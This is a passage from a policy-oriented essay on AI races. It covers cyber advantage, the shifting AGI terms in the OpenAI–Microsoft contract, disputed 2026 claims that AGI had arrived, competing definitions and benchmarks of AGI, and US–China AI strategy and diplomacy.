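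A country would also not want to keep such a secret indefinitely. American banks, companies and officials use the same cryptography as everyone else, so if their government hid a weakness to exploit it, they would be exposed too. In this case the companies and the government chose to warn the public within months, which reduced any intelligence advantage.

For these reasons, a cyber lead looks more like the "major strategic advantage" that Sotala describes than a decisive one. The leader could cause enormous damage, and in a war might disable a rival's defences at a critical moment. To dominate the rival permanently, the leader would have to keep finding new vulnerabilities as fast as the rival fixed them.

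### Did rivals change their pace?

The clearest change was among defenders. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies called for collective action in a joint letter (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

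On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used freely available hacking tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The attackers did not need the best model, so a race to build it has little bearing on the harm they do.

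Among the leading developers, the evidence of faster work is much weaker. GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos Preview result, and GPT-6 Astra went far beyond it, but both could have come from work that OpenAI would have done anyway. Companies were already competing to build better general models, and models that are better at programming are also better at hacking. A race in cybersecurity would therefore be hard to distinguish from the wider race. If the reports of a pause are accurate, the three American leaders slowed down in cryptography while continuing to compete elsewhere.

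Even less is known about states. China's top intelligence official has publicly expressed concern about American models, and the Chinese and American governments have since agreed to talk about AI. Concern can lead a country to speed up its own programme or to reach an agreement, and a country that decided to put more effort into AI code-breaking would have good reason to keep that effort secret.

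## The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause and the claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

OpenAI could give GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for cybersecurity without deciding whether the model was an AGI. But that question was once worth billions of dollars under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because some of Microsoft's most valuable rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI.

### A contract that depended on one word

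Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, receiving a licence to its technology and later a share of its revenue. The licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI wanted to keep a commercial investor from controlling technology as powerful as AGI.

The board had to apply the definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to the term, quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify which jobs count or how to measure "most".

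In the same charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. This could end a winner-takes-all race, but OpenAI would have to judge how close a rival was to AGI when it could hardly identify AGI in its own work.

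In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI: a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. According to *Wired*, Microsoft had to agree that a system met this test. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it has little to do with generality. A narrow system could pass by designing a series of very profitable drugs, and a true AGI could fail if competitors had equally good systems and drove prices down.

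Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until the panel verified one, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI built AGI before then, so it stood to lose much less from AGI than under the original clause.

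The panel addressed OpenAI's conflict of interest but not the vague definition, and the announcement included no test for the experts to apply. The experts would also have been under great pressure. If the revenue share was worth $10 billion a year, for example, declaring AGI a year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion at Microsoft's expense.

In April 2026 the companies switched to fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, concludes that the "until AGI" condition is gone. The announcement does not mention the panel or the research methods, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said that AGI no longer triggers anything in the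 contract.

| Terms | Who would decide | What would change at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would get no rights to the new technology |
| Profit test, reported in 2024 | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft would lose exclusivity, its revenue share and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

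The revisions also added a competitor, because the October terms let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as saying that the company had been "sort of set free". Suleyman wants it to become one of the world's top four AI laboratories. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, cost and technology decide who enters the race, but Microsoft had plenty of money and computers and had been held back partly by its contract with OpenAI.

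### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler cites a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

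In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman thought the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He said OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it had not happened like that.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest does not make the claim false. According to TechSpot (2026), it was his second such declaration of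 the year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents.

On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, because no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman and thinks he was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, that description does not include a way to test whether a system meets it.

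### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests proposed since 1950. It began by acknowledging that no test is generally accepted.

Alan Turing's imitation game is the oldest of these tests. A machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human, and the society counted evidence from earlier GPT models towards this test. Other tests require a body. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Nobody had tested Astra on many of the abilities in the collection.

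The society also warned against crediting one model with the achievements of another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form a computer could check. A company's whole collection of systems might count as generally intelligent on Drexler's view, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

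Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to achieve it. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models from earlier in 2026 scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard software used for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI's adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations, so Astra could build on earlier work.

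| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, so Astra's main difficulty under the standard conditions was probably keeping track of what it had learned rather than a lack of reasoning ability. With the adapter, it also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

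Both scores are legitimate. The higher one is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's software around it, while the lower one is a fairer comparison between models. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not. It adds that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

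### Seven definitions, different verdicts

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Their reason was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Like Morris and colleagues, they treat generality and level of ability as separate, so even a weak model could count as general.

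*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), set a higher standard and also concluded that AI had met it, seven months before Astra. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, they require breadth and real depth, but not perfection or mastery of everything. They reason that no individual person can do almost everything that people can do, yet we call people generally intelligent.

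Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that this changes what AGI has historically meant and that success on many tasks is not the same as intelligence. Gubrud's 1997 definition supports his point about the history, because it covered almost any industrial or military job that needs a human mind, far more than any one person can do. This older standard is also more useful for analysing an AI race, because a state gains more from a system that can replace its whole workforce than from one that resembles a single clever employee.

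Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT on the "emerging" row of their grid in 2023. To reach the next row, "competent", a model must match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one of office work. These scores measure the share of tasks completed, not how Astra ranks against people, so they don't establish which row it belongs on. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that Astra has reached "competent", and accuses sceptics of moving the standard towards superintelligence.

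Hendrycks and colleagues give a percentage instead of a yes or no, scoring GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A successor that also scored zero there but was perfect at the other nine abilities would score 90%. OpenAI's adapter does not fix this weakness, because remembering the earlier stages of a game is different from learning a job over several months.

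METR's guide sets one of the highest standards, requiring AI to do the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours, compared with about 170 working hours in a month. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, their time horizon would reach a working month in about ten months, but they would still fail half of the tasks of that length.

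| Definition | What it requires | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Open-ended abilities beyond the training task | Qualified by 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to a person's | Qualified by February 2026 |
| Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks ("competent") | Arguable |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown |
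| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57% |
| OpenAI's charter | Beating humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| METR | Nearly all non-physical work, including projects lasting months | Not yet |

The seven would therefore date the end of a "race to AGI" anywhere from 2023 to some time in the future, though they disagree little about what the models can do.

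### A model's best and its reliable performance

Most of these definitions also leave open how often a model must succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, a model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models answered every question several times.

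The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best consistent result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

As in the 32-step hacking test, small error rates add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake in about 5% of attempts. An agent that checks its own work can do better.

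The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a model that works only with text would have fewer problems. But the gap between best and reliable performance is real, and its importance depends on the use. A hacker can try again after a failed attack, so a model's best performance matters there, but a state planning to destroy a rival's missile submarines gets one attempt and needs a system that almost never fails.

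### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, that there is no threshold of capability at which AI will have sudden effects. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, which plainly worked when the Americans tested it and changed military planning at once. AI affects the economy only as companies develop products, reorganise work and train staff, which can take decades. A country that built AGI first would therefore gain little immediate advantage over one that was better at putting AI to use.

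Some people who build AI now describe the arrival of AGI as gradual. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find a turning point afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman thinks AGI has come in bits and pieces.

Events in September also gave their argument some support. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had jumped from under 1% to at least 62.7% within the year, without a comparable jump in the economy. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, set out to explain why the market did not react to Huang's announcement. The lack of reaction is weak evidence, because investors may have already expected such a model or not believed him.

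People who expect a threshold at automated AI research can reasonably reply that AI spreads slowly through the economy because thousands of organisations have to change how they work, while AI research can speed up inside a single company. Gradual improvement can also produce a threshold, because by Amdahl's law automating the last tenth of research can add more speed than automating the first nine-tenths did. Siegler thinks a loop in which AI speeds up AI research would matter far more than any declaration of AGI, and notes that earlier models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training.

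Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks to slow this process too, and a laboratory discovery still has to spread before it changes an economy. This argument is strong for factories and hospitals but weaker for cyberattacks, which need no cooperation from the organisations they affect. Kapoor and Narayanan may therefore be right that AGI is not a milestone, but automated research may still be one, and a laboratory could automate research with a system that fails several of the definitions in the table.

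### Racing towards a finish nobody can see

In the formal models, a race ends when somebody wins. The United States learned that its nuclear monopoly was over when its aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test of August 1949, but no comparable evidence would show that a rival had built AGI. In the week when Brockman welcomed the AGI era, Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their own leading models, and none of them treated the race as lost.

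If rivals cannot tell whether AGI has arrived, they also cannot learn that they have time. In Abraham and colleagues' game, holding back had to earn a country an extra 15 per round if AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in each round, but only 1.7 if the chance was 10%. A government that considers these two cases equally likely has an average estimate of 30%, so it needs an extra 6.4. If it then sees five rounds pass without AGI, the probability of the faster case falls to about 5% and the average estimate to 12%, so an extra 2 is enough.

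That calculation assumes the government would notice AGI if it arrived. If a rival could have it in secret, or if nobody agreed on what to look for, five rounds without any sign of AGI would be much weaker evidence, and the pressure to accelerate would last longer. Public claims would not help much, since the people making them often have a financial interest in being believed.

A promise to stop, share or slow down at AGI works only if both sides can tell when it has been reached. OpenAI and Microsoft had a detailed contract, courts to enforce it, and far more knowledge of the technology than any outsider, yet they stopped using AGI as a trigger and set dates and a cap on payments instead. Rival states know much less about each other's work and have no court that both would obey.

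## What the United States and China are racing for

The United States and China may have different goals for AI, although politicians often describe them as competing in a single race. One popular account traces China's part in that race to a board-game match.

### AlphaGo and China's national plan

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The board allows about 10^170 legal positions, far too many for any computer to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to search only a small fraction of those positions. It learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself.

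In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top player, three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Lawfare reported that Chinese censors had barred websites from streaming the match live, although official media covered it extensively.

Less than two months later, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national plan for AI. According to the translation in DigiChina's *China's ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), one of the plan's purposes was to build "China's first-mover advantage". It set goals for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

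The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, called the match against Ke China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked Americans into spending heavily on science and space. Some direct evidence supports this. According to Quartz, two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions.

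The order of events makes it hard to give AlphaGo the main credit, however.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council includes AI among 11 priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy |
| January 2016 | DeepMind reveals that AlphaGo has beaten a professional player for the first time |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese government bodies issue a three-year plan for AI |
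| October 2016 | The White House publishes a strategy for AI research |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes its national plan on 8 July and releases it on 20 July |

The plan was completed only six weeks after Ke's last game. It ranged from voice recognition to Arctic robots and military security, so officials could hardly have started it after the match. Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to influence them, but AI was already a national priority before AlphaGo had beaten any professional.

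Chinese companies had not waited for the plan either. A month before Ke's match, Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* (2017) described new AI laboratories at two of the country's three largest internet companies and a strong government push for AI in business. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an analysis asking what the plan was for if everyone important was already working on AI. Part of its answer was that the science ministry wanted to regain control of the field from other ministries and the national academies. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* emphasises domestic problems such as the cost of health care for an ageing population.

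Lee adds that Chinese investors provided 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, more than American investors for the first time. But that figure includes the months before the plan.

AlphaGo probably made the plan more urgent and more ambitious, but it did not create the policy. Even this modest effect is surprising, because AlphaGo gave its owner no economic or military advantage, and its lead in Go was short-lived. Tencent's program Fine Art was playing in tournaments by March 2017, and in January 2018 it beat Ke after giving him a two-stone head start.

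AlphaGo mattered because of what its makers might do next. Sputnik was also harmless, but the rocket that launched it could carry a nuclear warhead to America. DeepMind could apply the techniques behind AlphaGo to other problems, as it soon did with proteins. Participants at the Tokyo workshop thought that a specialised system might start a race if it was powerful enough. AlphaGo suggests that a system with almost no practical power can add to the pressure to race if it shows that a method works better than rivals had thought.

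### DeepSeek and the American response

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, surprised the Americans by releasing R1, a general-purpose model that reasons at length before it answers and that anyone could download. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, salaries and the purchase of chips. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump described DeepSeek's model as a wake-up call.

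As in China in 2017, the shock mostly helped people who had already made up their minds. Axios (2025) interviewed two members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Michael Kuiken recalled warning his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. Randall Schriver thought the news was "really quite helpful" while the administration was considering tighter export controls.

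Much of what looked like a response to R1 had also started before Nvidia's shares fell. President Biden's government had announced broad new limits on chip exports a week before R1 appeared. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1's release. On 23 January Trump ordered his staff to write an AI action plan, which the White House published six months later under the title *Winning the Race*.

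A follower can intensify a race without taking the lead. Unlike AlphaGo, which was the best in the world at its task, R1 was still slightly behind the leading American models. It alarmed the Americans because it had narrowed the gap, and because a general-purpose model that was nearly as good and much cheaper could compete with American products in every market at once.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

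Two months before R1's release, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of the report's ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

They proposed giving the government the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American suppliers must fill first.

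The commission defines AGI as systems that at least equal people in every kind of thinking and also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that matched a capable adult at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. A project director could not tell from this definition whether to stop at the first level or continue to the second, where the risk of losing control is probably much greater.

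Kuiken responded to that risk by saying that most people would rather see the American government with AGI than the Chinese one, although he accepted that there were dangers to confront along the way. This is a reason to care who controls AGI, but it does not help if nobody can control it. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, also reported for Reuters that the commission had given no specific investment strategy for the proposal.

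The closest thing to such a programme so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, compares it to the Manhattan and Apollo projects and aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Congress had already given the department some start-up money. More than 15 federal agencies had joined by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

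Genesis applies AI to science and engineering and does not aim to build AGI. The think tank IFP notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis has 26. The US government may see little need for its own AGI project because American companies are already spending far more than $5 billion trying to build AGI.

The commission has since changed its emphasis. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then its vice chair, told Reuters that its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news report. The commission warned that American companies have used up most of the open internet for training, while China is systematically collecting data from factories and other workplaces that is not available on the web. Such data would help most with robots and self-driving vehicles. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's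 *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, has a chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to trained models.

### What China appears to want

China's best-known current AI policy aims to get AI widely used. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a campaign to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The guidelines set targets of more than 70% adoption for intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets with models well behind the best in the world, as long as they were cheap and reliable.

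Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing is also pursuing dominance abroad through adoption of its AI. In Osaji's account, China's leaders recognise that the leading AI power may not be the one with the most powerful model, so they favour systems that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export.

It is hard to say whether Chinese developers chose this strategy or had to adopt it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their different direction to both government policy and constraints on the industry. American export controls have limited China's supply of advanced chips, which gives it good reason to concentrate on efficient models and practical uses even if it would prefer to build superintelligence. If the shortage explains China's priorities, they could change when its chip supply improves.

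Chinese companies talk about AGI much as American ones do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Liang and Wu do not set national policy, so their statements show only what some company leaders want, or what they want investors and recruits to hear.

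Official Chinese statements are harder to interpret because a key term is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary language model. An American who assumes the first meaning would conclude that the Chinese government is aiming at human-level machines, when the statement may refer only to systems like ChatGPT.

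Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it is trying to get there first. A government with a secret programme would try to give the same impression, but it would still need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. These are difficult to hide, so the lack of visible signs is real evidence that China is not racing.

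Some American politicians take a much darker view. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November calls the spread of Chinese open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China, backed by state policy and money. The committee chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned against that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later cost billions of dollars.

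This is a serious argument, but it concerns making other countries depend on a country's models, not reaching superintelligence first. A country seeking that dependence needs customers, and it can succeed with the second-best model. The committee also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. That is some evidence against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, because copying can keep a country close behind the leader but is a poor way to get ahead.

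Rendall and colleagues' conclusion would be weaker if China stopped releasing its most powerful models for anyone to download, as Fedasiuk (2026) expects in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*. Outsiders would then have to work out why. A company might close its models to make money, and a government might close them to prevent misuse, but closure would also be an early step in a race for a decisive advantage.

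### Being first or using it most widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed the main theory behind the view that adoption matters more than invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the greatest gains go to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, and that this takes decades. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and is useful in almost every industry. Many historians have assumed instead that a country rises by dominating a new industry and taking the early profits.

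In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts throughout American manufacturing. The United States trained many ordinary engineers who could use the new methods. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy.

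A late start can matter less than slow adoption. Suppose country A has a new technology five years before country B, but A needs 30 years to spread it through its economy and B needs only 15. If the technology spreads at a steady rate in each country, B catches up ten years after A began, when both use it in a third of their economies. Ten years later, B has finished and A has reached only two-thirds of its economy.

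Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing research than at spreading technology. AI Plus looks like an attempt to fix this weakness. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper, open models.

The main reply is that earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, could not do the research needed to improve themselves. If AI takes over AI research, the leader's technology may improve so quickly that a rival cannot compensate by using an older version more widely.

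The size of this effect depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose B uses AI twice as widely as A, but A's AI is six months ahead. Suppose also that the value of AI is proportional to its capability multiplied by how widely people use it. If capability doubles every two years, A's systems are only 1.2 times as capable, so B gets more from AI overall. If capability doubles every three months, A's systems are four times as capable, so A gets twice as much as B.

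The assumption that value rises in proportion to capability favours the leader, but a hospital that takes five years to change its procedures gains little from a model that improves every three months. Wide use also helps pay for research, so the two strategies support each other somewhat.

Ding's argument, like Kapoor and Narayanan's case against treating AGI as a milestone, is stronger for national wealth than for cyberattacks or AI research. The disagreement therefore depends on whether automated research will keep accelerating, which nobody yet knows. Two governments could look at the same models and pursue different goals. One that expects an intelligence explosion has reason to put everything into being first, while one that expects AI to resemble electricity has reason to train engineers and subsidise adoption.

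### How talk of a race can create one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of the University of Cambridge, distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes other countries look like enemies and discourages cooperation on safety. An actual race is dangerous whoever wins, because developers cut corners and tension between states increases. Victory could also concentrate power in the winner's hands.

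Talk can lead to a real race by changing what each side expects of the other. In a version of Abraham and colleagues' game, a country gains 25 by accelerating if its rival also accelerates, but loses 15 if its rival holds back. It does best to accelerate if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to do so. If speeches in the rival's parliament raise its estimate from 30% to 40%, it will start racing, even though neither the technology nor the rival's actual plans have changed. The rival will then see it accelerate and have a good reason to do the same.

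American scientists began the Manhattan Project partly because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but by 1942 Germany had given up any large-scale attempt to build one. Allied investigators learned this from captured papers in late 1944, and the project continued anyway. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme, so the American effort to beat Germany helped bring the Soviet Union into the race.

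Ó hÉigeartaigh believes that something similar could happen with AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his judgement that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and colleagues, examines the technology industry's role as a power broker in the rivalry. Companies have an interest in the story because a government that fears losing to China is more likely to fund AI and less likely to regulate it. Rendall and colleagues accept that some of the story's promoters sincerely believe it, and compare them with past groups that had special access to information and exaggerated foreign threats.

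American politicians use this language. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In April 2026, members of Congress wrote to the energy secretary about a contest for dominance in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy together (Office of Rep. Wittman, 2026). With so many prizes, it is hard to say what would count as winning, and almost any spending can easily be presented as necessary to the race.

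However, some of the competitive language came from China. Its 2017 plan mentioned a first-mover advantage seven years before the commission's proposal. The plan covered AI in general, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about superintelligence may still be right, but American officials had some reason to think China wanted to lead.

American policy has also been less consistent than the speeches. The government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not fully committed to racing either. They warn that China may feel forced to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold, but so far there is no clear case of China deciding to pursue superintelligence in response to American talk.

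### The talks of autumn 2026

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI shortly before President Xi Jinping met President Trump at the White House on 24 September. At the summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

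The United States and China agreed to continue their dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for one term. The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, while the Chinese government called it a dialogue on AI. Anyone who read only the American version could easily think the talks were about machines far more capable than people.

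*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. An incident channel between the two countries could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country damaged a network in the other, a quick call might persuade the victim that it was an accident and not an attack. The channel would not slow AI development, and it would help only if the country responsible knew what its systems had done and was willing to admit it.

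Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they were both very interested in superintelligence and had discussed it, but not how to define it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

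## Where laws and treaty drafts draw the line

A law or treaty has to specify which systems it covers, whereas Trump and Xi could discuss superintelligence without defining it. Lawmakers and campaigners have tried four criteria: how many tasks a model can do, how much computing power went into training it, whether it combines several dangerous properties, and what people expect it to lead to. The choice of criterion affects competition because developers can keep racing to build systems the rules don't cover.

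### Breadth in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models. A model counts as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Companies that offer such models must document how they trained them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

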